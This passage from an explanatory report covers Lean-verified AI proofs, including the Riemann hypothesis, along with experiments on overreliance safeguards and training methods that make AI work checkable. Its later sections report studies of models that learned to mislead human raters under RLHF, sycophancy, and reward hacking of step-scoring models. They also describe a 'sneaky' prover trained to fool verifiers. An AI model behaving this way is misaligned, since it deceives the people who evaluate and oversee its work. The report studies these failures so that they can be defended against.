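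A Lean version may help such a reader less than it appears to. A month before the big release, OpenAI had published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow, as both a paper and a Lean proof. A team led by Anders Hansen of the University of Cambridge found that the two contained different arguments. Hansen thinks the Lean code does solve the problem, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up*, and OpenAI said its models may have produced two distinct proofs.

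The result is probably correct, but a mathematician who studies the paper to learn why the checked proof works is not studying that proof. Lean did not check the paper, so the paper could contain mistakes even if the result is right.

### The Riemann hypothesis

The Riemann hypothesis, from 1859, concerns how the prime numbers are spread among the whole numbers. It is a claim about the zeta function, written ζ, which takes a complex number and returns another:

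*if ζ(s) = 0, and s is not −2, −4, −6 or another negative even number, then the real part of s is ½*

On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, published a proof that he had found with Claude over about six weeks. It consisted of 17,374,215 lines of Lean in 175,187 files, with a four-page note. The next day, the Lean and Mathlib communities certified the statement and the proof as correct. The Lean Focused Research Organization (Lean FRO), the non-profit that develops Lean, endorsed this certification.

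A day was enough to check the proof because nobody tried to read its 17 million lines. HeadTopics' *リーマン予想の証明をClaudeと共同で完成、Leanで検証完了* (2026) describes Sutherland's published log, which records that all the files compiled and that the proof relied only on Lean's three standard axioms, so it did not assume the hypothesis as an axiom. The log also records that two independent checkers accepted the proof, nanoda in about 28 minutes and con-leche in just over three.

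The statement was easy to confirm because Alpöge had not written it. Mathlib already contained a formal version of the hypothesis, which Loeffler and Stoll (2025) had described in *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* before anyone had a proof. They had also used the library to prove a classical theorem about primes, which would have been difficult if the definitions were badly wrong. Sutherland also checked whether the proof yielded a different statement known to be equivalent to the hypothesis. An error in the formal wording would be unlikely to pass both checks.

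Michael Rubinstein of the University of Waterloo repeated the checks and found no errors, according to Techno-Science's *An AI solves the Riemann hypothesis* (2026). The hypothesis is therefore proved, along with a version for a wider family of functions. The Clay Mathematics Institute, which offers a million dollars for a solution, has not decided whether to pay. Its rules also require publication, a wait of at least two years and general acceptance by mathematicians.

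Mathematicians have assurance that the proof is right but no argument they can follow, the reverse of what readers usually get from a chatbot's answer. Alpöge had a machine-written draft in ordinary mathematical prose, but it ran to more than 250,000 pages, and he called it an "unreadable travesty of slop". Hindustan Times' *Anthropic mathematician claims he and Claude proved Riemann Hypothesis* reports that, in a footnote to his announcement, he warned that his own account of the parts Claude worked out "might make zero sense".

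### The case against unread proofs

Richard DeMillo and Richard Lipton have objected to machine-checked proof for almost fifty years. In 1979, with Alan Perlis, they argued that people come to believe a theorem through a social process in which mathematicians read, criticise and use it. DeMillo and Lipton (2026), in *The Industrialization of Noise*, apply this argument to OpenAI's release, which they call "industrial pollution" of mathematics. They object to how such proofs specify their problems and to the regress of trusting one program to check another, and they question whether proofs that nobody can read are useful.

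On specification, they use Euler's formula for solids with flat faces,

*corners − edges + faces = 2*

Euler's formula says that the number of a solid's vertices, minus its edges, plus its faces, is 2. It works for a cube (8 − 12 + 6 = 2). Euler's contemporaries accepted his proof, but the calculation gives 0 for a solid shaped like a picture frame and 4 for a cube with a cavity inside. Mathematicians argued for about a century before they settled which solids the formula covers. DeMillo and Lipton fear that a model will get such details wrong and produce a flawless proof of an irrelevant claim, and that mathematicians will waste their time on its definitions.

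The compression theorem shows that this does happen. The objection is strongest for problems that had no agreed formal statement beforehand, probably including some of OpenAI's 372. It is weak for the Riemann hypothesis. The Riemann proof is also a clear counterexample to DeMillo and Lipton's prediction that, for truly interesting theorems, formal provers "will always report *FAILED*".

DeMillo and Lipton see a regress, because a kernel is itself software, and trusting it requires trusting the compiler that built it, the operating system underneath and the people who wrote all three. They wrongly add the language model to this list, because the kernel checks a proof regardless of where it came from. But the rest of their worry is real. In mid-2026, Lean's kernel accepted several invalid AI-generated proofs, including a supposed disproof of the Collatz conjecture, an open problem about sequences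 of whole numbers. By DeMillo and Lipton's account, nanoda, a separate checker for Lean proofs, missed the errors too.

That matters because the case for using several kernels depends on their failing separately:

*P(both accept a false proof) = P(first accepts it) × P(second accepts it, given that the first did)*

Suppose, for illustration, that each of the two kernels accepts one in every 1,000 false proofs. If their bugs are unrelated, both will accept one false proof in a million. If the second also accepts half of the false proofs that the first accepts, both will accept one in 2,000. AI may also make bugs matter more. A model rewarded whenever Lean accepts its proof could learn to exploit a bug as readily as to find a real argument.

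De Moura's argument for trusting only a small kernel predates DeMillo and Lipton's paper, so it isn't a direct reply to them. Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* adds that a proof checker is literal while a language model is statistical, so the two are unlikely to make the same mistake. That is true, but this difference would not have stopped the false Collatz proof.

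Two of the programs that checked the Riemann proof, con-leche and con-ron, come with formal proofs that they cannot accept an incorrect proof, according to Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). The programs also worked on an exported copy of the proof that could not run any code. Somebody could still doubt the hardware or the programs that checked those formal proofs, but the same doubts apply to aircraft software, and a human referee is much less reliable than such programs or hardware.

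DeMillo and Lipton also warn of a "Single Point of Collapse". Logic allows anyone to derive anything from one false statement, so a single error in a shared library could undermine everything built on it. This is a fair reason to keep auditing kernels. But the damage would be easier to repair than they suggest, because anyone can run the whole library through a corrected kernel overnight or over a few weeks, which is impossible with a literature that exists only on paper.

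### What an unread proof is good for

DeMillo and Lipton's last objection applies even if the statement is right and the kernel is perfect. A proof that nobody can read then provides only one bit of information, verified or not verified, and they put its usefulness at "effectively zero". As a test, they propose submitting a single result to a meeting of the American Mathematical Society and sending somebody who can explain it and answer questions from the audience.

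By his own account, Alpöge would have struggled with that test in November. But the test measures whether a person understands a proof, not whether the theorem is true. Knowing only that a theorem is true can also be valuable. Large parts of number theory, and some results in computing, depend on a general form of the Riemann hypothesis, and researchers who relied on the version that Alpöge proved can now drop the condition. DeMillo and Lipton answer that hardly anyone goes back to remove such conditions, and that the interesting part of a conditional theorem is valuable either way. Mathematicians may feel this way, but an engineer who needs to know whether an algorithm works would disagree.

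The complaint is stronger as a claim about what mathematics is for. In *The fall of the theorem economy*, Bessis (2026) writes that one of his best theorems was easy to state and prove once he had the right definitions. Finding those definitions was the hard part, and other mathematicians have since built on them. Yet the profession gives its best jobs to the people who prove the hardest theorems. Bessis therefore thinks AI could ruin mathematics as a career while barely affecting the part he values most.

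Terence Tao, a Fields medallist who has done much to promote both Lean and AI, accepts that the Riemann proof is progress, but The New Indian Express' *An AI-yo moment for mathematics* quotes him as saying "We’ve learned almost nothing mathematically" from it. He compares the method to strip-mining. Mathematicians value a famous problem partly for what they discover while failing to solve it, and a sudden machine solution removes the reason to explore.

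There are signs that people can come to understand these proofs later. OpenAI's October release included a 49-page proof of a weaker form of the Riemann hypothesis. A few weeks later, Maksym Radziwiłł of New York University said he had condensed the argument to half a page, according to Superinteressante's *Por que os matemáticos ainda não conseguem ler a prova de Riemann*. Rubinstein has drafted an explanation of the methods in the full proof. Condensing seventeen million lines would be a much bigger job, and Yu and Jia warn that some machine proofs may have no short version.

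Lean can also help mathematicians decide what deserves this effort. DeMillo and Lipton are right that human attention is scarce, and that a company that publishes hundreds of unread papers at once uses up other people's attention. But this objection applies more to the 400 or so results without a Lean version than to the 300 with one, because a mathematician who starts on a checked proof at least knows she won't spend a month on it only to find a sign error.

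### Where nobody can write down what success means

A proof checker is useful only if somebody can state exactly what the answer has to achieve. This is possible for some problems outside pure mathematics. For example, Amazon's cloud division has used Lean to verify Cedar, a language for writing rules about who may open which files or run which programs. A company that uses Cedar can state precisely who should be kept out.

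In medicine and law, statements exact enough for a machine to check usually cover only part of the question. A program can confirm that a prescription is below the maximum dose for a patient's weight, but not that the patient should take the drug, which depends on whether the diagnosis is right and how much she would mind the side effects. Software can confirm that a quotation appears in a published ruling, but not that the ruling supports a lawyer's argument, which even judges may disagree about.

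Formal proof can still be useful in such fields if people remember what it covers. An economist might prove in Lean that a certain auction gives every bidder a reason to bid honestly, assuming, perhaps, that bidders know what the item is worth to them and don't collude. The proof would not show whether the bidders at next month's auction fit those assumptions, but a minister who heard only that the design was "mathematically verified" could easily think it did.

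In policy, people also often disagree about the goal. For an AI system that decides which disability benefit claims need a closer look, one formal target would limit the number of people who receive money they aren't entitled to, and another would limit the number of disabled people who are wrongly refused. A system could provably meet the first and do badly on the second. Mathematicians had agreed on the statement of the Riemann hypothesis long before Claude proved it, but there is no such agreement here to write into a specification. If a model wrote the specification as well as the solution, it would in effect choose between the two targets, and most of the people affected would never see the line of code that set the target.

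## Trials of safeguards for the person who reads the answer

When no proof checker can verify an answer, the person who reads it has to decide whether it is right. Researchers have tested designs that make people think before they see the AI's answer, tell them how sure the model is, or remind them that it may be wrong. Most of these designs make people accept fewer wrong answers. But people can do that by accepting fewer answers of every kind, in which case they also reject many right ones.

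### Less reliance or better reliance

Some invented numbers show the difference. Suppose an AI gives 100 answers, 80 of them right and 20 wrong.

| Reader | Accepts right answers (%) | Accepts wrong answers (%) | Wrong answers accepted | Right answers rejected | Judged correctly |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No safeguard | 90 | 70 | 14 | 8 | 78 |
| Distrusts every answer more | 70 | 50 | 10 | 24 | 66 |
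| Tells right from wrong better | 90 | 40 | 8 | 8 | 84 |

A reader who distrusts answers in general avoids accepting four wrong ones but also rejects 16 right ones. This is worthwhile only if accepting a wrong answer does more than four times as much harm as rejecting a right one, which may well be true of advice about a dangerous drug but is seldom true of a recipe.

Experiments can make general distrust look harmless, because researchers often use an AI that is wrong about half the time so that they can observe enough mistakes. With 50 right answers and 50 wrong ones, the first two readers would each judge 60 correctly.

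In the Theta experiment by Kim and colleagues, links to sources led people to rely less on wrong answers and more on right ones, a better result than general distrust. Two-sided explanations also reduced reliance on wrong answers and increased it on right ones, but Palod and colleagues tested them on only 25 people.

### Deciding before seeing the answer

Cognitive forcing means designing a decision process so that people have to think before they can accept a suggestion. Doctors use versions of it, such as checklists and a deliberate pause before they settle on a diagnosis. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, applied the idea to AI advice.

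Their 199 participants looked at pictures of meals. For each meal, they had to pick out the ingredient with the most carbohydrate and replace it with something that tasted similar but contained less. A simulated AI identified the right ingredient in 75% of the meals. In the rest, it missed that ingredient and suggested replacing another one. To explain its suggestions, it estimated how much carbohydrate each replacement would cut and how similar it would taste.

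Two ordinary designs showed the suggestion and the reasons immediately. The three forcing designs made people choose first, wait 30 seconds or press a button to see the suggestion. The results did not differ clearly among the three, so the table combines them.

| Picking the right ingredient | No AI (%) | Suggestion shown immediately (%) | Cognitive forcing (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right, all meals | 42 | 56 | 57 |
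| Right when the AI was wrong | 49 | 8 | 27 |
| Followed the AI when it was wrong | – | 64 | 48 |

Forcing reduced overreliance by a quarter. Yet when the AI was wrong, people with a forcing design still did much worse than people who had no AI. Their overall score was also no better than with the ordinary designs, so they must have lost ground on the meals that the AI got right. The size of that loss follows from the other figures:

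*share right when the AI is right = (overall share right − 0.25 × share right when the AI is wrong) / 0.75*

This gives about 72% for the ordinary designs and 67% for forcing. These figures are approximate because the paper's averages include statistical adjustments, but they suggest that forcing made people somewhat more distrustful of good advice as well as bad.

Buçinca and colleagues also write that people gave the worst ratings to the designs that reduced overreliance most. The ratings only partly support this. People found the forcing designs more complex (2.95 on a five-point scale, compared with 2.64), but the differences in trust (3.72 and 3.91) and in willingness to use the system often (3.62 and 3.78) could easily be due to chance. The dislike was mild, at least in a study that took 15 minutes. Someone who had to wait 30 seconds for every answer at work might feel more strongly.

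To see who benefited, the researchers used a short questionnaire on "need for cognition", which is how much a person enjoys effortful thinking. When the AI was wrong, forcing raised the share of fully correct decisions, including the best replacement, from 2% to 11% among people who scored high. Among people who scored low, it rose from 3% to 6%, which could be chance. The two groups gained almost equally on the easier part of the task, picking the right ingredient (from 8% to 29% for high scorers and from 9% to 26% for low scorers).

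Forcing does not always work. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites an experiment in which 373 people judged psychiatric patients' risk of violence. Three forcing designs failed to reduce the bias that AI recommendations introduced, particularly among people with a low need for cognition.

People who decide first can still be swayed by an argument they see afterwards. In the hiring experiment by Chen and colleagues, everyone made a choice before seeing the recommendation, yet the AI's reasoning still made them agree with it more. Because everyone chose first, the experiment can't show whether the reasoning would have swayed them more if they hadn't. Fernandes and colleagues recommend that chatbots draw out users' own reasoning before showing the model's. The hiring results suggest that this may help but won't be enough.

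### Words of doubt

A model can also state its uncertainty in words. *I'm Not Sure, But* (Kim, Liao and colleagues, 2024) gave 404 people eight yes-or-no medical questions. One group had no AI, and the rest saw answers from a fictional AI search engine that was right on half of the questions. Two of these groups saw a hedge in half of the answers, either in the first person ("I'm not sure, but it seems...") or in general terms ("There is uncertainty, but it seems...").

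When the system hedged in the first person, people were less confident in it, were less inclined to agree with it, and gave more correct answers. They seem to have improved because they accepted fewer of the system's wrong answers, though they still accepted some. General hedges had similar but weaker effects, which could be due to chance.

The gain in accuracy is surprising because the researchers chose at random which answers to hedge, so a hedged answer was no more likely to be wrong than any other. Since the AI was right half the time, rejecting hedged answers without checking them would not have improved people's scores. A likely explanation is that doubt led people to check the answers, since they could open the linked sources or use any other resource. If so, hedging would help much less when people have no other source to check.

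Microsoft's *Linguistic uncertainty expressions*, a page of advice for designers, recommends first-person hedges because of this experiment. It also warns that attempts to reduce overreliance can backfire and advises designers to test them on actual users. Testing is sensible because small changes of wording can greatly affect how much people rely on an answer. In a trivia task described in *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024), people relied on 4% of answers that began "I'm not sure, maybe it's", 52% of those that began "I'm pretty sure it's" and 84% of those that began "I'm pretty confident it's". All the percentages are multiples of four, which suggests only about 25 judgements per phrase.

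### What the model can tell and the reader can't

Random hedges are useful in an experiment, but a product would need to hedge the answers most likely to be wrong. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) tested whether models have information about how likely an answer is to be wrong, and whether that information reaches the reader.

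They measured a model's confidence by the probability it gave to its chosen answer, which users normally don't see. They then showed 301 people the model's answers and explanations, and asked how likely each answer was to be right. To compare the two kinds of confidence, they calculated

*P(a random right answer gets a higher confidence than a random wrong one)*

A score of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect.

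| Model | Model's own confidence | Reader's confidence after the usual explanation |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.75 | 0.59 |
| PaLM 2 | 0.75 | 0.60 |
| GPT-4o | 0.78 | 0.59 |

The models' own confidence was a fair guide to which answers were doubtful, but their explanations conveyed hardly any of this. People's calibration, or how closely their confidence matched the share of right answers, was also poor. Steyvers and colleagues grouped the judgements by confidence, took the difference between average confidence and the share of right answers in each group, and averaged these differences, weighted by group size. For GPT-3.5, the average difference was about 29 percentage points, whether or not people considered themselves knowledgeable about the topic.

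The researchers also varied the length of the explanations. For GPT-3.5, the long ones had a median of 115 words and the short ones 34. A third version gave only the answer and how sure the model was. Longer explanations made people more confident but no better at telling right answers from wrong ones: they scored 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 with none. This is a bad sign for reasoning traces, which can run to thousands of words. But length made no clear difference in the hiring experiment.

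Finally, Steyvers and colleagues looked at what happens when the wording matches the model's confidence. People had seen "I am not sure", "I am somewhat sure" or "I am sure" regardless of how confident the model was, so the researchers kept only the judgements where the phrase happened to fit. In these, people's confidence was better calibrated and better distinguished right answers from wrong ones. But the researchers made this selection afterwards, so nobody had used a model whose wording consistently matched its confidence. People who did might learn to take its expressions of uncertainty more seriously.

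More accurate confidence didn't lead to better answers. On the multiple-choice questions, people gave the model's answer 82% of the time. When they chose a different one, they were right in 33% of cases, and the model's answer was right in 39% of them. Knowing that an answer is doubtful can still help a patient decide when to call a doctor, an option these participants didn't have.

### A figure in place of an argument

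If an AI's explanation mostly persuades, a designer could leave it out and show only the model's confidence. Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026) compared showing explanations with showing confidence in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*. They first gave 27 students visual puzzles that asked them to find the missing picture in a pattern. The students solved 37% alone, 50% after seeing the AI's answer and 49% after also seeing an explanation. The explanation did not improve their score, but it made them more confident.

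When the AI disagreed with them, the students switched to its answer 82% of the time if they had been least sure of their own, and 36% of the time if they had been most sure. Relying on confidence in this way is reasonable if people know when they are right, but otherwise it leads them to keep wrong answers too.

Next, 100 students solved similar puzzles in five groups of 20. The AI was right on six puzzles out of ten. One group saw its answer with a written explanation, and another saw the probability it gave to each option. A third experiment gave 80 other students logical reasoning questions from the LSAT. The table shows how often people accepted the AI's right answers, and how often they replaced its wrong answers with the right ones.

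| Shown with the answer | Puzzles: accepted right (%) | Puzzles: corrected wrong (%) | LSAT: accepted right (%) | LSAT: corrected wrong (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probabilities | 75.8 | 37.5 | 55.0 | 35.0 |
| Model's explanation | 84.2 | 16.2 | 89.2 | 47.5 |
| Expert's explanation | – | – | 68.3 | 36.2 |
| Nothing | – | – | 62.5 | 27.5 |

On the puzzles, people corrected 30 of 80 AI errors when shown probabilities and 13 of 80 when shown explanations. This is weak evidence that probabilities work better, because each group had only 20 people, with four wrong answers each. The paper's August 2026 revision reports p = .055 for the differences among the groups, just short of the usual standard for significance, and drops a stronger claim made in an earlier version. The two groups also used different AIs. Claude 3.7 Sonnet wrote the explanations and chose the accompanying answers, while a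 specialised puzzle-solving network supplied the probabilities and its own answers, so one AI's mistakes may have been easier to spot.

On the LSAT questions, people who saw explanations did best, getting 72.5% right. The AI alone got 60% right, and people who saw probabilities got 47%. The explanation group's lead in accuracy is unlikely to be due to chance. The evidence on corrected errors is less certain, because the paper reports the same test statistic for corrections as for accuracy, and one of the two is probably a mistake.

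This result conflicts with the experiment by Fernandes and colleagues, where summaries of GPT-5's reasoning didn't improve LSAT scores. Unlike Fernandes and colleagues, Cohen and colleagues tested science and engineering students, paid them 10 shekels for each right answer, and presented explanations with a fixed answer rather than in a chat. Finding out which of these differences matters would take a larger experiment.

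Probabilities can only help if they are lower for wrong answers. On the puzzles, the network often spread its probabilities over several options, which at least showed people that the answer was uncertain. On the LSAT questions, ChatGPT-5 often gave a very high probability to a wrong answer.

People may not make full use of an AI's probabilities, even when these are informative. On the puzzle data, Cohen and colleagues tried a simple rule that took the AI's answer when its top two probabilities were far apart and otherwise kept the person's. The rule got 69.5% right, compared with 60.5% for the people who had seen the same probabilities. The comparison favours the rule because the researchers applied it afterwards to the same data. Users may also not know what an uncertainty figure means. In *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (2026), several people who used an AI for medical questions complained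 that nobody had explained how the system arrived at its uncertainty values.

### Three remedies side by side

Remedies are hard to compare across experiments because the tasks and participants differ. Bo, Wan and Anderson (2024), in *To Rely or Not to Rely?*, therefore tested three remedies in one experiment with 400 people. Everyone answered each question alone, saw advice from GPT-4o and then answered again. One group saw the plain advice, and another saw it with a reminder to verify the information. A third group saw it with red and pink highlighting on words to which the model had assigned lower probabilities. The last group saw advice that argued for an answer without stating it.

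The researchers counted only cases where the advice differed from the person's first answer. The ratio in the table is the share of right advice that people followed, divided by the share of wrong advice they followed. A ratio of 1 means they could not tell right advice from wrong.

| LSAT questions | Followed right advice (%) | Followed wrong advice (%) | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain advice | 66 | 56 | 1.17 |
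| Reminder to verify | 71 | 44 | 1.62 |
| Highlighting | 52 | 38 | 1.35 |
| Answer left unstated | 58 | 37 | 1.54 |

With highlighting and with the unstated answer, people followed less advice of both kinds, much like the distrustful reader in the invented example. Bo and colleagues conclude that the remedies reduce overreliance but generally don't improve appropriate reliance. It is more accurate to say that they found no clear improvement, because the ratio rose in all three groups but only the increase for the reminder was statistically significant (p = .04).

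The reminder's success is hard to trust, though it would be very welcome, since the reminder is the easiest remedy to apply and took people hardly any extra time. The result comes from only two LSAT questions, and the researchers made so many comparisons that one result at p = .04 is unremarkable. The reminder also did not clearly improve the ratio on the second task, in which people guessed how many chickpeas or jellybeans were in a jar.

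General distrust was clearest in the jar task. The advice with the unstated answer left out the last step of the calculation, so people had to do it themselves. The share who moved their guess at all towards the advice fell from 91% to 67% when the advice was helpful, and from 85% to 57% when it was unhelpful. Relative to the time they took on their first attempt, they also spent nearly twice as long on the advice as people who saw it in full. Many probably decided that the calculation wasn't worth the effort, as the cost-benefit account predicts.

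People who saw highlighting rated the advice as less accurate and less helpful, and said it gave them less confidence. Yet they became more confident after a wrong decision about whether to follow the advice than after a right one.

### Reasoning models, experts and time

Very few trials have tested these safeguards with reasoning models. The original experiment on cognitive forcing used a simulated AI, and those on wording used a fictional search engine or older chatbots. Palod and colleagues tested two-sided explanations on answers from DeepSeek-R1. The hiring managers decided before reading Gemini's reasoning, but without a comparison group. None of these trials added a hedge or a reminder to a full reasoning trace. The effect of doing so is hard to predict, because traces already contain many expressions of doubt and a reader might not notice one more.

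The participants were mostly students and paid online workers, even when the questions were medical. Professionals might benefit more from an honest statement of uncertainty, because they may know enough to replace a doubtful answer with a better one. Steyvers and colleagues' participants could seldom do this.

None of these trials followed people for weeks. Half of the participants in Bo and colleagues' trial finished in less than ten minutes. The Turkish school experiment with a tutoring chatbot ran for longer, but it measured learning rather than which answers students accepted. Bo and colleagues warn of "alarm fatigue", in which people learn to ignore a warning that appears every time. They modelled their reminder on the notices that chatbots such as ChatGPT already display, which regular users have presumably seen hundreds of times.

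## Safeguards in training: making models' work easier to check

Developers can also train a model to produce work that is easier to check, but training can just as easily have the opposite effect. A model learns whatever earns a reward, and it may earn one by pleasing people or reaching the right answer, without giving an argument that people can check.

### When approval is the reward

Most chatbots learn partly from human feedback. People rate a chatbot's answers, a second model called a reward model learns to predict the ratings, and the developer trains the chatbot to give answers with high predicted ratings. If raters overlook some mistakes, this training can reward the chatbot for making its mistakes harder to notice.

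*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested whether this happens. One model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice, and another wrote short programs. Thirty-five experienced readers had three minutes to judge each answer against the passage. Ten students who knew the programming language Python had ten minutes to judge each program and could run it.

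For the passages, the reward came from a reward model trained either on judgements of similar arguments or on general chatbot ratings. For the programs, the reward depended on passing the two easiest tests, because the students mostly checked programs with a few simple tests of their own. The table compares each model before and after this training.

| Task and reward | Rise in approval (points) | Wrong answers accepted, before (%) | Wrong answers accepted, after (%) |
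|---|---|---|---|
| Passages, similar arguments | 6.0 | 41.0 | 65.1 |
| Passages, general ratings | 9.4 | 46.7 | 70.2 |
| Programs | 14.3 | 29.6 | 47.9 |

The answers hardly became more correct. Before training, an argument for a wrong answer might start by defending one answer and end by defending another. After training, the arguments were consistent, and some included invented statistics that readers found convincing. The programs became more tangled, so the students relied on their own tests, which the wrong programs often passed. People tried at least as hard as before. When Wen and colleagues rewarded correctness instead, the models misled people much less often.

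*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* is weak evidence that ordinary training teaches models to mislead, though researchers often cited it as proof. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll examined its code in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* and found that it had cut the passages to about a tenth of their average length during training. GPT-4o judged roughly 87% of the questions impossible to answer from the shortened passages. The reward models never received the passages. Unable to find the right answer, the trained model picked the same letter about 98% of the time and learned to argue for it.

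Chandna and colleagues repeated the training with the general reward model, using a newer language model and complete passages. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, whereas it had stayed near 50% in the original. They did not repeat the tests on people or rerun the other two versions. In the programming task, the code had cut off about a third of the problem descriptions, which may have had a smaller effect.

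Wen's team replied in *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF?*, the forum version of the critique, that many developers shorten texts in training. They said they had withheld the passages from the reward model to imitate raters who have no time to check a long source. That doesn't justify the original claim to have used a standard method, but it shows when the danger is real. If whoever gives the reward can't tell right answers from wrong ones, a model can only improve its score by being more persuasive. Raters will face this problem more often as models take on work that few people understand.

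Other evidence also suggests that approval is an unreliable reward. *Machine Bullshit* (2025) reports that training on human feedback raised the share of top-rated answers to more than 80%, but also increased empty rhetoric, vague wording, unverified claims and true but misleading statements. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) offers an explanation for a related fault, models' tendency to agree with users' mistakes. If raters prefer answers that accept their premises, the reward model scores agreement highly, and training then makes agreement more frequent. This fault has appeared in a commercial product, a version of GPT-4o that OpenAI withdrew after users complained about its flattery (Pres, Li and colleagues, *It's Time to Optimize LLMs for Self-Consistency*, 2026).

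### Rewarding each step

DeepSeek's recipe avoids the problem of approval by rewarding correct final answers, but it gives a correct answer the same reward even when the reasoning is bad. In *Let's Verify Step by Step*, Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023) had people judge the steps as well. In one problem, a fraction with numerator *x* and denominator 3*x* − 7 equals 2/5, and the model has to find *x*. The steps 5*x* = 2(3*x* − 7) and 5*x* = 6*x* − 14 are both correct. If the model then wrote *x* = 7 instead of *x* = 14, a labeller would mark that step as wrong, and the later steps would not count.

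The team, at OpenAI, collected 800,000 such labels on 75,000 solutions, and deliberately chose many solutions that looked convincing but had wrong answers. It used the labels to train a step-scoring model, which reads a solution and estimates after each step how likely that step is to be right. The score for the whole solution is

*score = P(step 1 is right) × P(step 2 is right) × … × P(last step is right)*

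Ten steps scored at 0.98 each multiply to an overall score of 0.82. If one step's score falls to 0.30, the overall score drops to 0.25, and the low step score also shows a reader where to look.

Lightman and colleagues had a model write many solutions to each problem and kept the one with the highest score. This method solved 78.2% of a sample from MATH, a set of competition problems. On 234 questions from exams too recent for the model to have seen, it was right 72.9% of the time, compared with 63.8% when the scoring model was trained only on final answers and 61.3% when the most common answer was chosen.

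These results are about choosing among finished solutions. Lightman and colleagues never used the scores to train the model that wrote the solutions. Training is a much harsher test because it reinforces anything that raises the score. In *Reward Under Attack*, Tiwari, Tomar and colleagues (2026) trained a small model using only scores from publicly available step-scoring models. The scores rose above 0.9 out of 1, while fewer than 4% of the answers were right. The problems were far too hard for such a small model, so low accuracy was expected, but the scores should have been low too. With one scoring model, the small model learned to write elaborate but flawed reasoning. With another, it wrote almost nothing, which left few steps to mark as wrong.

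Tiwari and colleagues somewhat overstate their findings when they conclude that these scoring models detect fluent text rather than sound reasoning. Rewording a solution hardly changed its score, and one model gave much lower scores when the researchers paired a solution with the wrong question, though the other mostly did not.

Developers can also go wrong in how they combine step scores. *ScalePRM* (2025) describes a reward that depended 40% on the average step score, which led models to split simple operations into many tiny ones. Suppose a solution has four sound steps and one bad one, so 80% of its steps are sound. If the model splits each sound step into four, 16 of 17 steps are sound, or 94%, but the mistake is still there. Multiplying the scores has the opposite weakness, because every extra step with a score below 1 lowers the product. Under a different reward, solutions in the same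 project shrank to a single step, which would not help a reader either.

Another problem is that paying people to label 800,000 steps is expensive. *LeanPRM* (2026) lists cheaper sources of labels. One method, Math-Shepherd, has a model continue from a step many times and labels the step by how often the model reaches the right answer. Like Du and colleagues' measure of a step's importance, this label depends on what the model does next, so a false step that the model usually corrects can get a good label. *LeanPRM* takes labels from the Lean proof checker and uses them to train a model that reads ordinary prose. These labels can't reward a step for sounding right, but they are available only for arguments that someone can translate into Lean.

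### Prover-verifier games

Rewarding a model only for its final answer can also make its working unreadable. In *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) trained a model from the GPT-4 family this way on school arithmetic problems. It became very accurate, but began to solve each problem in several ways, and its solutions eventually became largely unintelligible. According to OpenAI's *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of language model outputs* (2024), people with limited time made nearly twice as many errors when judging these solutions as when judging those from less heavily trained models.

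Kirchner and colleagues then tried to train for accuracy and legibility together, with a game between a large model, the prover, and a much smaller one, the verifier. The verifier had about a thousandth of the prover's training computation and stood in for a human reader who is less capable than the model. The game runs in rounds:

1. The verifier practises telling right solutions from wrong ones.
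2. The prover writes new solutions under one of two instructions. As the helpful prover, it earns a reward for right solutions that convince the verifier. As the "sneaky" prover, it earns a reward for wrong solutions that convince the verifier.
3. The verifier trains again on a mixture that includes the new solutions, so tricks that worked before stop working.

In one problem, Aliya is 3, Shawna is three times as old as Aliya, and Shawna's father is five times as old as Shawna. The helpful prover worked out 3 × 3 = 9 and 5 × 9 = 45. In the first round, the sneaky prover wrote that 5 × 9 = 36, an error that anyone who knows the multiplication table can spot. By the third round, its arithmetic was correct, but it gave Shawna's age as 3 × 5 = 15 and her father's as 75. A reader has to go back to the question to catch that mistake.

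Over the rounds, people who had 45 seconds per solution became faster and more accurate at judging the helpful prover's work. By the end, they judged it as well as they had judged the model's solutions before this training, and the model was now much more accurate. It is encouraging that training against a small model helped human readers without anyone having to ask people what they found clear.

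The helpful prover gained only about half as much accuracy as a model trained for right answers alone. *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (Kim and Lee, 2026) reports that the two solved about 60% and 80% of problems, respectively. A company that sells answers would find that difference hard to accept.

The evidence is also limited to one set of easy problems with known answers, and the game needs known answers to decide who earns a reward. People also became worse at spotting the sneaky prover's mistakes, although this finding comes from a pilot study that Kirchner and colleagues call potentially flawed. As a by-product, the method produces a model trained to fool its checkers. This model can help developers test checkers, but they would need to keep it away from users.

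Kim and Lee propose to avoid the loss of accuracy by using two models. The solver works out the problem in whatever way works best. The translator then rewrites the solution so that a small verifier can check it, and must keep the solver's answer. In their test, the solver got 57.0% of problems right on its own and 56.9% with the translator, compared with 22.3% for their version of the original game. The models were small and old, and Kim and Lee did not test whether people found the translations easier to check.

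They call the translator "faithful" because it keeps the solver's answer, which is a much weaker condition than reporting how the solver reached it. The translation is an after-the-fact explanation. It may help someone check the answer, but an auditor couldn't use it to find out whether the solver used a patient's race.

### Training for faithfulness

That auditor needs a trace that records what influenced the answer. Jia, Benton and Easley (2026), in *Faithfulness as Information Flow*, try to train models to write one. They start from the route that information takes through the model. In a faithful trace, the question influences the answer only through the written steps:

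*question → trace → answer*

If a model reads a hint in the question and copies it straight into the answer, information has taken a shortcut around the trace. Jia and colleagues divide faithfulness into three requirements. The trace must contain enough information to settle the answer. Once someone has the trace, the question should tell them almost nothing more about the answer. And the answer must change if the trace changes. In the notation of information theory, where *H* is uncertainty and *I* is shared information, the first two are

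*H(answer | trace) is low*

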